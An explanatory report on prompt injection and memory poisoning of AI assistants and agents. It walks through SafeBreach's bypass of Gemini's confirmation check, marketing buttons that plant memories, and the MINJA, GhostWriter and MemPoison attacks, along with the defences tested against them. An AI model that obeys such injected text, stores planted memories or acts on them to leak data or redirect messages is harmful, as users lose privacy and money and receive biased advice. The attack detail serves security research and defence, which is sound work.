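Researchers at the security company SafeBreach attacked Gemini's voice assistant and found that how the assistant asks also matters. Nassi, Cohen and Yair had earlier demonstrated 14 attack scenarios against Gemini, using material such as emails, calendar invitations and shared documents. Some relied on delayed tool invocation, which ties a command to a later reply from the user, such as "yes" or "thanks". Google then blocked that method. SafeBreach's *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026) reports that Gemini refused every attempt to open a smart window this way.

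The lead researcher found that the command still worked if Gemini asked whether the user wanted the window open and the user said yes, even when hostile text had made Gemini ask. He inferred from trial and error that Google's check compared Gemini's last output with the user's reply and allowed the action if the two fitted together. Google has not published how the check works.

To exploit it, he needed Gemini to ask a question that the check would register but the user would not understand. The hostile text arrived in a phone notification, for instance from WhatsApp or Slack, and entered the conversation when the user had Gemini read out new messages. It could make Gemini ask for permission in a language the user did not speak, then ask a harmless question in English. It could also put the request for permission in the text of a link, which appeared on the screen but which Gemini did not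 read aloud, so someone driving would hear only the harmless question. When the user answered the harmless question, Gemini treated the answer as consent to the request.

SafeBreach calls this Fake Context Alignment, and used it to make Gemini save "Danny" as the user's name in long-term memory and schedule a task to read the user's recent messages at 8 p.m. every day. Because the memory belongs to the account, the false name could follow the user from a phone to a computer or smart speaker. SafeBreach's older method had failed to write to memory, and SafeBreach suspected that Google applied a stricter check there. The misplaced "yes" passed that check too. SafeBreach did not measure how often the attack worked.

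So asking the user to confirm an entry gives little protection if the attacker can write the question. A safer design would have the app, outside the model's control, show the proposed entry and a button that nothing in the conversation can press. A voice assistant would need fixed software to read the entry aloud in the user's language. Google instead relied on its content classifier, a separate model that looks for hostile instructions, and told SafeBreach in November 2025 that improvements to it had stopped the attacks.

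It is hard to see where a confirmation step could prevent the search-history attack. Having to approve every search before Google logs it would be tiresome. Users had already allowed Gemini to read their history, but they could not have known what a website would later add to it. A warning before Gemini sent saved information to an outside address might have stopped the theft, but the false searches would still be in the history. Google could instead leave out searches that another website starts, or keep them away from Gemini. This would lose a few genuine searches, such as those that begin with a link on someone's page, but it would not depend on the user noticing anything.

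### The inferred profile in 2026

Google has since added a Personal Intelligence feature that lets Gemini draw on Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube history and Search. Engadget's *Gemini can now pull context the rest of your Google apps* reported that it launched for paying subscribers in the United States and was off by default. Users choose which apps to connect, and Google says the Search connection also includes data from Maps and Shopping. After users opt in, every new chat uses the feature unless they turn it off for that chat.

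All this material can be far too large for Gemini 3's context window, which holds a million tokens. Google's *Building Personal Intelligence* describes a technique called "context packing", which selects and synthesises the relevant pieces for the model. If an attacker's false search were selected, it might reach the model as part of a summary, with no sign that it came from a single odd query.

There seems to be no published attack from 2026 that corrupts this newer profile through false searches. SafeBreach's memory attack became public in June 2026, but Google had mitigated it the previous November. Another attack, by the security company Miggo, used connected calendar data and did not alter the memory store. The Hacker News' *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (2026) explains that the attacker sent an invitation with instructions in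 its description. When the victim later asked Gemini about their schedule, Gemini wrote a summary of their private meetings into a new calendar event. In many company calendars, the attacker could read this event. The victim saw a harmless answer and did not have to approve the new event. Google has fixed this flaw.

Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that indirect prompt injection is not a problem that can be solved once and then left alone. He lists user confirmation and limits on which tools Gemini may use one after another among Google's deterministic defences, which follow set rules and which staff can change faster than they can retrain a model. He also reports that training has lowered the success rate of attacks, but gives no figures. SafeBreach's work suggests that even a set rule can fail if it relies on the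 conversation to establish what the user agreed to.

Deleting false searches may not remove their effects at once. Google warns that Gemini's answers may not change until days after a user deletes data from a connected app. Information that has already come up in a Gemini chat can also persist there, so the user has to delete that chat and disconnect the app as well. A quicker way to check a strange answer is the "Try without personalization" option, which generates the response again without the user's data. A large difference between the two responses would be a reason to look through the history, though not proof of tampering.

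## Companies that write themselves into assistants' memories

In February 2026, Microsoft reported that ordinary businesses were trying to plant memories in the AI assistants of people who visited their websites. Their "Summarize with AI" buttons open the visitor's own assistant with a request to summarise the page and remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft calls this *AI Recommendation Poisoning*. Its report is the clearest evidence so far of attempted memory poisoning outside the laboratory, though Microsoft did not measure how often the attempts succeeded.

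### What Microsoft counted

Microsoft's Defender security team reviewed links to AI assistants that appeared in email traffic over 60 days. It found 50 distinct prompts meant to influence an assistant's memory for promotional purposes. They came from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health, legal services and food, and one of the companies sold security products.

Some later accounts confused the number of prompts with the number of companies. The OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks*, an AI-generated summary on an incident-tracking site, says that over 50 companies were involved. Help Net Security's *That “summarize with AI” button might be manipulating you* gives the correct figures.

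Microsoft also mentions "public web patterns", but its count comes from email, so it would miss any button whose link nobody had emailed. Nor does the count show what share of "Summarize with AI" buttons contain a memory request, because Microsoft doesn't say how many harmless ones it saw.

Microsoft published a search query that its customers can run on their own email. It looks for links whose domain contains an assistant's name and whose prompt contains words such as "remember", "trusted" or "cite". It would miss links to Google's AI Mode, which have an ordinary Google address, and links that open Grok through the X website. It would also miss shortened links, which hide both the domain and the prompt. If Microsoft used a similar query for its own count, it probably missed some prompts. Microsoft also reports that every prompt contained wording meant to make the effect last, but a search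 for such wording would find few prompts without it.

### A request that seems to come from the user

The buttons open the assistant in the user's account with a prompt already in the message box, using the same kind of link that Tenable tested on ChatGPT. Microsoft found attempts aimed at Copilot, ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Grok.

Microsoft invented a website called ProductivityHub to show the process, and The Decoder's *Some "Summarize with AI" buttons are secretly injecting ads* describes the screenshots. The button's link leads to Perplexity, and hovering over it shows the full address, including the prompt. The prompt tells the assistant to summarize an article and to remember the site as the best source of productivity advice. A later screenshot shows an assistant's saved memories, where the site's claim about itself now appears under "Interests" as a new entry describing ProductivityHub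 as the user's preferred source.

The attacks on ChatGPT and Gemini mostly hid instructions in material the assistant read. Here the instruction arrives in the user's own message, which makes it harder to stop. Google restricts Gemini's tools after Gemini reads outside text, but it may not have read any when the button's request arrives. Even a model that ignored every instruction on a web page might save the entry, because users are allowed to ask an assistant to remember things. To distinguish the button's request from one the user wrote, the software would have to record that the message came from a link.

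Microsoft says the prompts run automatically when the user clicks. That may no longer be true of ChatGPT, because OpenAI's restriction on automatic submission had reached all users by 30 April 2025. A visitor who clicks a company's button should now have to send the message themselves, and could delete the memory request first. But people who want a quick summary have little reason to read the prompt closely.

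### From a blog post to a health question

Suppose a company sells St John's wort, a herbal remedy for low mood that can make the contraceptive pill less effective. A woman reads an article about winter tiredness on its blog and clicks "Summarize with AI". Her assistant opens with a prefilled request to summarize the article and remember the company as an expert source on mood and sleep. She sends it and gets an accurate summary, but the assistant also saves a memory entry saying that she prefers this company's advice.

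Two months later, she asks the assistant whether anything natural might help with her mood. The entry is about mood, so the retrieval step adds it to the context. The assistant looks at the company's website first and finds a product page that doesn't mention contraception. It recommends the remedy and cites the page. She buys it, believing the assistant has compared the options, and does not learn of the risk to her contraception.

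This could happen without anyone at the company intending it. The marketing department wanted the assistant to cite its blog more often, and the assistant applied that preference to a medical question. The attempt could have failed, for instance if the woman had deleted the memory request or the assistant had checked a better source before answering.

In Microsoft's main scenario, a finance chief clicks a summary button on a blog, and the assistant saves the claim that Relecloud, a fictional company, is the best cloud provider to recommend for enterprise investments. Weeks later, the assistant recommends Relecloud, and the finance chief's firm signs a contract worth millions.

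That entry is stronger than most of the prompts Microsoft quotes from real companies. Six of the seven combine a request for a summary with an instruction to remember something, usually to treat the company as a source or authority. The seventh contains advertising copy for a sales platform. None contains an instruction to recommend the company first, although Microsoft mentions such instructions in its introduction. The milder wording can still affect a purchase, because a company's own website will usually praise its products.

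Microsoft also warns that an assistant told to trust a website might extend that trust to comments and forum posts on it. An outsider could then post a malicious prompt there, and the assistant might trust it because of the company's entry in its memory. This is plausible, but Microsoft reports no test of it.

### Buttons as a marketing product

Microsoft traced the prompts to tools that anyone could use. Metehan Yesilyurt, a marketer, had published the method behind them in June 2025. In *Why "AI Share Buttons" Might Be the Smartest Growth Hack*, Yesilyurt (2025) called it CiteMET, for "Cited, Memorable, Effective, Trackable", and described it as "SEO for AI memory". SEO, or search engine optimisation, means adapting a website so that search engines rank it higher.

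He provided a free link generator and a plugin for WordPress, the website software. LLMrefs, a company that tracks how often AI assistants mention brands, maintains a package of ready-made code for web developers. According to Pkg Stats' *citemet*, the package is advertised as a way to build "brand presence in AI conversation memory". Microsoft named both the package and the link generator in its report, but had removed the mention of the generator by September 2026. In August, LLMrefs' *CiteMET grows your LLM traffic with AI share URL buttons* was still promoting the method.

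Yesilyurt suggested that shops send customers the links before Black Friday through newsletters, product pages and QR codes on television, so that the brand would already be in their assistants' memories when they asked what to buy. He noted that free ChatGPT accounts might not be able to summarise a page from its address alone, and advised companies to put their brand name in the prompt. An assistant could therefore save a recommendation for a company whose page it had never read.

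He wrote that the method was working and showed charts of visits from AI assistants. But he did not compare pages with the buttons to similar pages without them, and a visit from ChatGPT does not show that ChatGPT stored anything in its memory.

Not all AI buttons are designed to alter memory. Yesilyurt's five main sample links each contain an instruction to treat his site as an expert or trusted source, or to cite it in future. But his templates for shops, news sites and recipe blogs contain only requests for ordinary help, such as comparing a product with its alternatives or adapting a recipe. A visitor can't tell from a label such as "ChatGPT" which kind of request a button sends.

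### The MITRE ATLAS entry

MITRE had told Schwartzman that it could not issue a vulnerability number for his ChatGPT finding, but it lists the general technique in ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The main entry, *AI Agent Context Poisoning*, covers attempts to change an agent's behaviour persistently through the text in its context. One branch covers earlier messages in the same conversation. Another, *Memory*, says that attackers can inject memories through direct or indirect prompt injection. They may want to leak private conversations or manipulate the user for some hidden purpose.

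Microsoft calls MITRE's main entry "Memory Poisoning", a narrower name than MITRE's own title. It also classifies the buttons as prompt injection and as malicious links. The entry gives security teams a common name for the method, but it doesn't establish that a particular product is vulnerable or that attacks are common. insidejob's unofficial copy from April 2026, *AI Agent Context Poisoning*, rated the technique "Demonstrated", which it defined as shown in research or controlled settings.

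### Attempts without measured effects

Microsoft reports no figures for how many people clicked the links, how many assistants stored a memory, or how many later answers changed. Clicks would be the easiest to count, and Microsoft published a query that lets some customers identify employees who clicked such links. Measuring the effect on memory and later answers would require access to people's assistants or a controlled test of each product.

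Microsoft is cautious in parts of its post, calling the prompts attempts and saying that their "effectiveness and persistence" varied between assistants and over time. In several cases, it could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported earlier. Elsewhere, it calls the manipulation "invisible and persistent" and tells readers that their assistant may already be compromised. It also says users wouldn't know how to check, then explains how to open the memory settings and delete suspicious entries. The cautious statements fit the evidence better, because Microsoft's single demonstration shows that an assistant could save such an entry, but not how long the entry lasted or whether it changed a recommendation.

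The food blog Leite's Culinaria added AI buttons in June 2025. Search Engine Land's *AI buttons*, by the search consultant Casey Markee, reports 5,416 clicks on the blog's button for ingredient substitutions and 745 on the one for summarising a recipe, about 8% of the clicks on the four functions he lists. Visits from ChatGPT rose from 232 to 1,835 between one five-month winter period and the same period a year later, though this may be because more people were using ChatGPT to find recipes. Markee doesn't say whether the buttons asked assistants to remember the site. His figures show that people use AI buttons, but not that the buttons affect memory.

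### Where search optimisation becomes manipulation

In ordinary search optimisation, a company changes its own pages to influence what people find online, and the search engine ranks those pages against everyone else's. If the pages get worse or the search engine detects a trick, it can lower their ranking for all users at once.

A memory entry gives the company an advantage before the assistant compares it with competitors. Competitors cannot see the entry because it is stored in one person's account, where it looks like that person's own preference. It can also remain after the page that produced it is gone. Microsoft compares the technique to adware, software that stays on a computer and displays advertising without the owner's informed consent.

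Markee thinks this treats a convenience as an attack. He accepts that hidden instructions to override the assistant's rules are prompt injection, but says most AI buttons open a prompt that users can read, edit or ignore. His example is a cod recipe on the blog Platter Talk, with a button that asks the assistant to summarise it and to associate the site with quick seafood dinners in future. He compares this to saving a bookmark, because the memory entry affects one user's assistant and does not retrain the model or change anyone else's search results.

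The comparison with a bookmark works for a button labelled "Remember this site", which Markee says some blogs use, because a person who clicks it has asked for the memory. It works less well for a button that mentions only a summary, even if the full prompt appears after the click. Unlike a bookmark, which does nothing until its owner opens it, a memory can affect answers to questions that don't mention the site. Each entry affects only one person, but a popular website can offer the same button to all its visitors.

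Other techniques are harder to classify. In *CiteMET Method Part 2 AI Memory Optimization*, Yesilyurt writes that search optimisation gets content discovered, CiteMET gets it remembered, and the two work together. He also reports adding an "AI Learning Note" to the end of his posts. Clear headings and a short summary help any reader, including a language model, but a note on how the model should regard the author is closer to an instruction, even when everyone can see it.

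Microsoft's search engine, Bing, allows some optimisation for AI but forbids manipulation. According to Search Engine Journal, Bing's guidelines of February 2026 recognise "Generative Engine Optimization", which means making pages easier for AI systems to use and cite. They advise websites to state facts directly and keep each page to one topic. They also have a full section against prompt injection and other attempts to interfere with the language models in Bing or Copilot. This distinction is workable because a memory request is meant to fix the model's assessment in advance, rather than give it better information to assess, as a clear page does.

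### Countermeasures and later counts

Microsoft says Copilot filters known injection patterns, separates the user's instructions from outside content, and lets users inspect their memories. Separating instructions from content may not help much with these buttons, because their text arrives as a user instruction. Filtering is more promising, though it has to allow requests from people who want Copilot to remember a website. Microsoft doesn't say which of its measures stopped the behaviour it could no longer reproduce.

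Search engines can also penalise the websites. Bing has prohibited prompt injection since July 2024 and can demote offending sites or remove them from its results, according to Search Engine Land's *Prompt injection added to Bing Webmaster Guidelines*. The original rule covered attacks on models that Bing uses, so it might apply more readily to a button that opens Copilot than to one that opens ChatGPT.

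Google made a similar change on 15 May 2026, which PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* describes as a clarification of existing rules. In November, Google's policy counted attempts to manipulate AI responses in Google Search as spam, for which Google can lower a site's ranking or remove it from the results. The policy does not mention the memories of other companies' assistants. Markee argued that Google had no clear way to penalise a site for being saved in a user's ChatGPT memory. Google cannot see that memory, but its crawler could find the link on the company's page, so detection seems possible if Google chose to extend the rule.

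In April 2026, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang published a broader count of instructions aimed at AI systems in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses from October 2025, added results from two other search services, and confirmed about 15,300 injections. Roughly 1,500 of these tried to manipulate someone's reputation. One website accounted for 541 copies of a prompt that told AI systems to treat the site as the authority on a topic and trust no other source.

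Khodayari and colleagues searched for known attack phrases, mostly variations on telling a model to ignore its earlier instructions. That search would usually miss a button that sends an assistant a polite request to remember a company, so their count is not a larger version of Microsoft's. They also tested whether 13 models would follow injected instructions while summarising a page. Compliance reached 8% for smaller models reading plain text, and was between 0.2% and 1.1% when the models received the page with its structure intact. Those rates may understate the risk from memory buttons, because their requests reach the assistant as the user's own words and don't involve breaking any rules.

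### Have criminals started using it?

Microsoft says that every case it found involved a real company, and none involved hackers or scammers. In November 2026, IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* reported a similar view from David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the security firm Conscia, who said that attackers do not yet use memory poisoning widely and that most demonstrations come from researchers. He expects criminals to adopt it as a quiet way to keep influencing an assistant after the first attack.

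Kasabji gives no data, but his view carries some weight because security firms have little commercial reason to play down a threat. Criminals also have simpler ways to steal money and passwords, and the attacks on ChatGPT often stopped working when OpenAI changed the product.

The lack of known cases is weaker evidence than it would be for ordinary malware because, as Kasabji points out, a poisoned memory may leave no malicious program, stolen password or compromised account for security tools to find. Microsoft's published query searches for promotional language, so it could easily miss a fraudster's prompt to save a false payment instruction. Kasabji's assessment therefore reasonably describes the known cases, but it is little help in estimating how many have gone unnoticed. He recommends recording where each memory came from and requiring a person to approve payments and other irreversible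 actions.

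## Screening what an agent stores

When several people share an agent's memory, one of them can poison it for the others just by asking questions. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, NeurIPS, 2025) demonstrated this with an attack called MINJA. The attacker has an ordinary account and cannot edit the memory directly or influence what other users ask.

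### How questions become false records

MINJA targets agents that save each question together with the steps they took to answer it. When someone asks a similar question, these agents retrieve a few of the saved entries and use them as worked examples. One agent in the experiments, EHRAgent, answers questions about hospital patients by writing code that searches their health records.

Suppose an attacker wants this agent to look up patient B whenever a doctor asks about patient A. The attack has three stages:

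1. The attacker asks about patient A and adds an invented reason for using patient B's data. The agent repeats the reason in its working, looks up patient B and saves the result as an example.
2. The attacker asks more questions about patient A, leaving out a little more of the explanation each time. The agent retrieves its earlier examples and copies the false reason from them.
3. Eventually the attacker asks a plain question, and the agent supplies the false reason itself. It saves a normal-looking question with corrupted working, which it may retrieve when a doctor asks something similar.

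Dong and colleagues call the false reason a "bridging step" because it connects a question about one patient to an answer about another. Some agents save a record only if the user is satisfied with the answer, but this doesn't protect against the attack because the attacker is the user judging the answer.

The researchers tested MINJA on agents for health records, online shopping and general-knowledge questions. On average, 98.2% of the attacker's questions produced the corrupted reasoning, as did 76.8% of the later test questions. The second figure ranged from 57% on one set of health records to 98.9% on a shopping agent running GPT-4o. Later accounts usually give the two results as above 95% and above 70%. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* attributes them to three smaller models, but those models were used in a later study that re-examined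 the attack.

### A memory that already has the right answer

In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) repeated the attack on a health-record agent. When the agent's memory was empty, the attack succeeded 62% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 53% on Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers then gave the agent six correct records before the attack, two of them about the targeted patient. The success rate fell to about 7% on GPT-4o-mini and to zero on Llama.

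The two records about the targeted patient probably explain much of the difference. In the main MINJA experiments, the other users' questions never mentioned the attacker's target, so the agent had few closely matching records to copy besides the false ones. In the later study, the agent could find correct examples about the same patient and copy those instead.

Success rose again, to 38% and 27%, when the agent retrieved ten records instead of three. By then the attacker was asking four poisoned questions, so ten records were roughly the whole memory.

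Sunil and colleagues expect the attack to be much harder in a real hospital, where the memory could contain millions of records. But a false record competes mainly with records that resemble the doctor's question, and most of those millions would concern other patients. Their experiment was small, with one pair of patients and at most four poisoned questions, compared with the 15 that Dong and colleagues used on health records.

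Dong and colleagues varied the number of ordinary questions from 25 to 100. The attack's success rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1% on one set of health records, but stayed above 80% on another set and on the shopping agent. The headline figures come from conditions that favour the attacker, but a memory that holds many ordinary questions does not reliably stop the attack.

### What separate stores would change

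Consumer assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude keep a separate memory store for each user, so MINJA in its original form could not carry a false record from one account to another. ChatGPT's "Improve the model for everyone" setting lets OpenAI use people's content for training. It does not place one user's memories in another user's context, although Dong and colleagues suggest that users can share saved memories through it.

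If each user has a separate store, the attacker has to take over the victim's account or get hostile text in front of the victim's assistant, as Rehberger and Tenable did. Separation closes one route into the store but does not screen what arrives by the others. A false entry might even have more influence in a personal store, which may contain few correct entries on the same subject.

Separation also removes the benefit people seek from sharing an agent's memory, which is that one person's solved problem can help the next. *MemPoison* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Claude Tag, an Anthropic agent for the workplace chat service Slack. It serves everyone in a channel and builds a shared memory of what they discuss. A member of the channel, or someone who has hijacked a member's account, could try to plant a false entry in that memory.

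### Poison by email

*When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) introduces GhostWriter, an attack that works even when each user has a separate memory store. It targets assistants that automatically save information from incoming email and calendar invitations.

In their main example, the attacker emails the user, claiming that a colleague has a new address. The agent saves the address, and when the user later asks it to write to the colleague, the message goes to the attacker. As in the tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, the attacker words the text to match the user's likely requests.

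Torres and colleagues combined five memory systems with four language models and ran 16 scenarios five times each. The agents' memories already contained a simulated working week. The agents stored the false information in about 98% of tests, and it then changed their behaviour at an average rate of about 60%.

The 98% is due more to the design of the memory systems than to the attacker's skill, because most of them saved nearly everything. Two systems, Mem0 and ExpeL, transform information before saving it and sometimes lost the harmful part in the process.

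ExpeL also had the lowest rates of changed behaviour, from 28% to 63% depending on the model. ExpeL stores past actions as examples, and the models were less likely to rely on an example than on a stated fact. But ordinary prompt injection worked against ExpeL 92% of the time, while it almost always failed against most other systems.

### AM-Sentry and its cost

The same researchers built AM-Sentry, a defence that checks memories before the agent saves them and again before it uses them. The check before saving has three versions. In the simplest, a language model decides whether the memory is likely to be useful.

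In the middle version, the model gives the memory four scores between 0 and 1, for its origin (*o*), reliability (*r*), type (*t*) and usefulness (*u*). Ordinary software then calculates

*U* = 0.6*u* + 0.4*r* and *V* = *t*(1 − *o*),

where *U* measures the memory's value and *V* its danger. AM-Sentry saves the memory only if *U* is above 0.4 and *V* is below 0.6.

An instruction has a type score of 1, and an untrusted email has an origin score of 0.2. An instruction in such an email therefore has a danger score of 0.8, and AM-Sentry rejects it. But contact information has a type score of only 0.1, so a colleague's supposed new address in the same email has a danger score of 0.08. If the model also rates the address as essential, *U* is at least 0.6 and AM-Sentry saves it. The formula can therefore admit the email that Torres and colleagues use to illustrate their attack. In their tests,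 this version let through at least 70% of the poisoned memories on GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

In the strictest version, one model scores each memory on a seven-point checklist, which includes whether the memory could do harm, whether it contradicts other memories and whether anyone could verify it. A second model then reviews the scores and the source information for signs that hostile text has manipulated the first model. This version let through about 15% of poisoned memories on three of the models, but 77% on Llama 3.1 8B, which handled the detailed format poorly.

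Before the agent uses retrieved memories, a model checks them and removes suspicious ones, such as instructions from untrusted sources. With this check and the strictest saving rules, fewer than 12% of attacks succeeded on the same three models, and about 20% succeeded on Llama.

The agents lost little usefulness. Torres and colleagues asked them to recall facts and carry out tasks from the simulated week, including ones where a deadline or meeting had changed. Under the stricter settings, the score for matching the reference answers typically fell by 0.01 to 0.04 (on a scale from 0 to 1) with A-Mem, one of the memory systems. This score does not reflect the time and expense of the extra model calls.

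The larger uncertainty is that the researchers did not test AM-Sentry against an attacker who knew about it. An attacker who knew the middle version's formula, for instance, could present every false claim as a fact or a contact detail.

### Keeping only the important facts

Some memory systems block attacks even though they weren't designed to. Mem0, LangMem and A-Mem extract the facts that seem important and rewrite them, rather than saving a conversation word for word. Wang and colleagues found that this can make an attack fail, because the system may drop part of the planted text as irrelevant, reword it so that later questions no longer match it, or split it into separate entries so that the agent retrieves only a harmless half.

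In tests on a personal assistant, MINJA succeeded 45% of the time when the system stored text unchanged, but only 3% with Mem0 or LangMem. The success rate of AgentPoison, an older attack that activates when a later question contains a chosen phrase, fell from 72% to 2%. A-Mem gave less protection, with success rates of 26% for MINJA and 31% for AgentPoison.

Wang and colleagues designed an attack, MemPoison, to survive this filtering. It also uses a trigger phrase, but the phrase resembles a name and is part of a natural sentence containing the false claim. Systems that summarise text tend to keep names and are less likely to separate a name from a claim that depends on it. They also chose the phrase so that questions containing it would retrieve the false entry and other questions usually would not. With one false entry planted among 2,000 genuine ones, the attack on the personal assistant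 succeeded between 83% and 95% of the time, depending on the memory system.

The trigger phrase also limits the attack, because it has to appear in a later conversation. An attacker could hide the phrase in a document that the user asks the assistant to read, but would then have to reach the same user twice. A planted preference for a brand of drink needs no trigger, since an ordinary question about drinks will retrieve it.

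Two further filters did not stop MemPoison. One discarded entries that a language model rated as unlikely text. At its strictest setting, 40% of attacks still succeeded, and the assistant's accuracy on ordinary questions was 71%, compared with 86% at the loosest setting. The other used a second model to rewrite both the memories and the users' questions, but attacks still succeeded at rates of 77% to 89%.

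The choice of memory writer made a bigger difference. In Hermes, an open-source agent, the model that talks to the user also decides what to store. MemPoison succeeded against Hermes 12% of the time with Claude Opus 4.6, 71% with GPT-5.4 and 96% with GPT-4o. In an earlier test, where a separate system chose the memories and Claude only wrote the answers, the attack succeeded 88% of the time.

Wang and colleagues conclude that Claude's safety training helps more when Claude decides what to store than when it uses what is already stored. Even in Hermes, Claude stored the false entry in 20% of attempts, and it seems to have followed roughly three in five of the entries it stored. The planted text was a harmful medical recommendation presented as the user's preference. A changed email address would look less suspicious.

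### What injection detectors miss

Dash and colleagues sort memory attacks into six classes by how the attacker gets content stored. They tested these on two agents, Hermes and OpenClaw, that used the same language model. The table gives the share of attempts in which the attacker's content reached the agent's memory.

| Class of attack | What the hostile text does | OpenClaw | Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|
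| Explicit command | Orders the agent to save something | 18% | 43% |
| Conditional command | Gives an order that takes effect after a common reply, such as "yes" | 68% | 76% |
| Repetition | Repeats a claim so that it survives when the agent condenses the session | 45% | 85% |
| Plausible fact | States a false fact that fits the agent's saving policy | 8% | 65% |
| False precedent | Describes a past success that never happened | 32% | 73% |
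| Planted procedure | Adds a harmful step to a task that the agent turns into a reusable skill | Not applicable | 58% |

Hermes has a looser policy on what to save than OpenClaw. It also loads its memory at the start of every session, while OpenClaw reads its memory only when the model calls a search tool. Once a plausible false fact was in memory, it influenced a later session 42% of the time on Hermes and 6% on OpenClaw. Multiplying these rates by the rates at which false facts were saved gives an overall success rate of about 27% for Hermes and 0.5% for OpenClaw. Both used the same model, so the difference comes from the software around it.

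Detectors can look for the patterns that commands and repetition leave, but plausible facts, false precedents and planted procedures look like ordinary information. Dash and colleagues tested four prompt-injection detectors on both kinds of attack. The best, PromptArmor, caught 68% of the attacks overall, with 84% of those that had a recognisable pattern but only 42.5% of the others. It raised false alarms on only 1% of harmless inputs, while two of the other detectors flagged about half of them.

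The detectors still missed many memory attacks after being trained or adapted for them. PIGuard's detection rate rose from 38% to 48%, while PromptArmor's fell to 62%. When Torres and colleagues used ChatGPT to run PromptArmor, it caught 85% of their emails that gave orders, but only 6% of those that stated false facts or made polite requests.

A detector does better if its developers already know the attack. Dong and colleagues told GPT-4o to look for claims that one patient's data was under another's name, and it caught 131 of 135 poisoned questions on one set of health records. With the same instruction, it caught none of the 135 poisoned questions on the shopping agent. When told to flag anything risky, it caught 53 of those 135, but it also flagged 34 of 50 harmless questions on the health records.

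### Labels, scores and quarantine

Prompt hardening (adding warnings to the model's instructions) and spotlighting (marking outside text as data) are meant to change how the model reads a document. Other safeguards apply to the memory itself. Forcepoint, a security company, proposes several in the plan that TechRadar describes. In Forcepoint's example, a web page contains a hidden claim that a certain company is the official provider for emergency travel bookings, and an assistant saves that claim to memory.

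*Provenance* is a record of where a stored memory came from and whether the user confirmed it. In this case, the label would show that the entry came from a web page and that the user had never approved it. The software could attach the label without judging the text, so polite wording would not prevent this. Dash and colleagues recommend using such labels to give entries from untrusted sources less weight or to set them aside, though their experiments did not test this.

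A label shows where an entry came from, but not whether it is true. MINJA's false records come from a legitimate user, and so does the request that a company's "Summarize with AI" button places in the message box. The label can also become misleading as the agent works. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a set of tests for memory poisoning, distinguishes whether the original false entry survives from whether it spreads into new ones. An agent that acts on a false memory may save what it did as a new memory, which would appear to come from the agent's own experience. To prevent this, the software would have to copy the original label to everything the agent derives from the entry.

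Risk scores combine several warning signs into one number. Forcepoint would raise the score for language meant to shape future behaviour and for a company or web domain new to the assistant. It would give extra weight to anything about payments, bank details or security contacts. However, the score may reflect only the confidence of the model that assigns it.

Sunil and colleagues tested a scoring system on 101 poisoned questions. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the system rejected all 23 memories that reached it, so the agent stored nothing. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151 memories and gave each one the highest possible score, although 54 of them were poisoned. A later filter based on the same scores would have removed none of the poisoned memories.

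Contradiction checks compare a new memory with the existing ones. If the store already lists an official travel provider, the web page's claim conflicts with it, and Forcepoint's system would hold the new entry until the user confirmed it. But if the store lists no travel provider, the check finds no conflict. Legitimate changes, such as a colleague's new address, also cause conflicts, and the check cannot determine which version is right.

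Holding an entry in quarantine until the user confirms it lets the user, rather than the software, decide whether it is true. This works only if the user knows the answer and reads the request carefully. SafeBreach's attack on Gemini showed that the request must also come from outside the conversation. An assistant that saves many memories a day would produce too many requests to read carefully, so quarantine seems best suited to entries that could cause serious harm, such as payment details. Provenance labels would help the software choose which entries to hold.

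Expiry removes or discounts old memories, which limits how long a false one can do damage. But Dong and colleagues point out that an attacker can plant a record just before the victim asks a question. Wang and colleagues found that MemPoison still succeeded 90% of the time after 40 rounds of harmless conversation in a system that forgets old memories. Over those rounds, the assistant's accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 94% to 86%, so forgetting reduced accuracy more than it reduced the attack's success rate.

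### Attacks that build up slowly

Most of these checks examine one entry at a time, so an attacker can split the harmful content across several. *Benign Alone, Harmful Together* (2026) describes an attack that uses tasks and stored experiences that each appear harmless. The attack in *MemIncept*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, uses innocent-looking questions whose records influence the agent only in combination.

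An attacker can also spread the harm over time. In Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories*, a researcher describes a study done with Hadis Karimipour at the University of Calgary. They examined 2,614 simulated attack trajectories, which are the sequences of steps an agent takes across interactions. The attacks were of four types: chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering and slow drift. Backdoor and slow-drift attacks could pass evaluations that checked only individual steps, and became apparent only when they affected later interactions.

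A harmful backdoor entry does nothing until a particular request arrives. For example, an agent's memory might contain a note that a certain supplier's invoices are already approved. Saving the note looks like routine record-keeping, and when the agent later pays an invoice from that supplier, it appears to be following an established rule. A reviewer can detect the problem only by connecting the payment to the note and checking where the note came from.

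Slow drift gets a large change past screening by splitting it into small ones. For example, an agent might approve expenses up to £500, with a check that blocks any memory entry raising the current limit by more than 20%. An attacker who plants ten entries, each raising the limit by 10%, passes the check every time and ends up with a limit of about £1,300. Comparing each new limit with the original £500 would expose the attack at the second entry, when the total increase reaches 21%. This comparison requires a trusted record of the starting value that later memories cannot overwrite.

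Monitoring an agent's whole sequence of actions causes false alarms because normal work can look much like an attack. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) examines one possible warning sign, an agent consulting its memory just before sending a message. This also happened in harmless sessions, unsurprisingly, since looking up an address before writing an email is one of the main uses of a memory. The paper recommends using such signs to select sessions for closer inspection, rather than as proof of poisoning.

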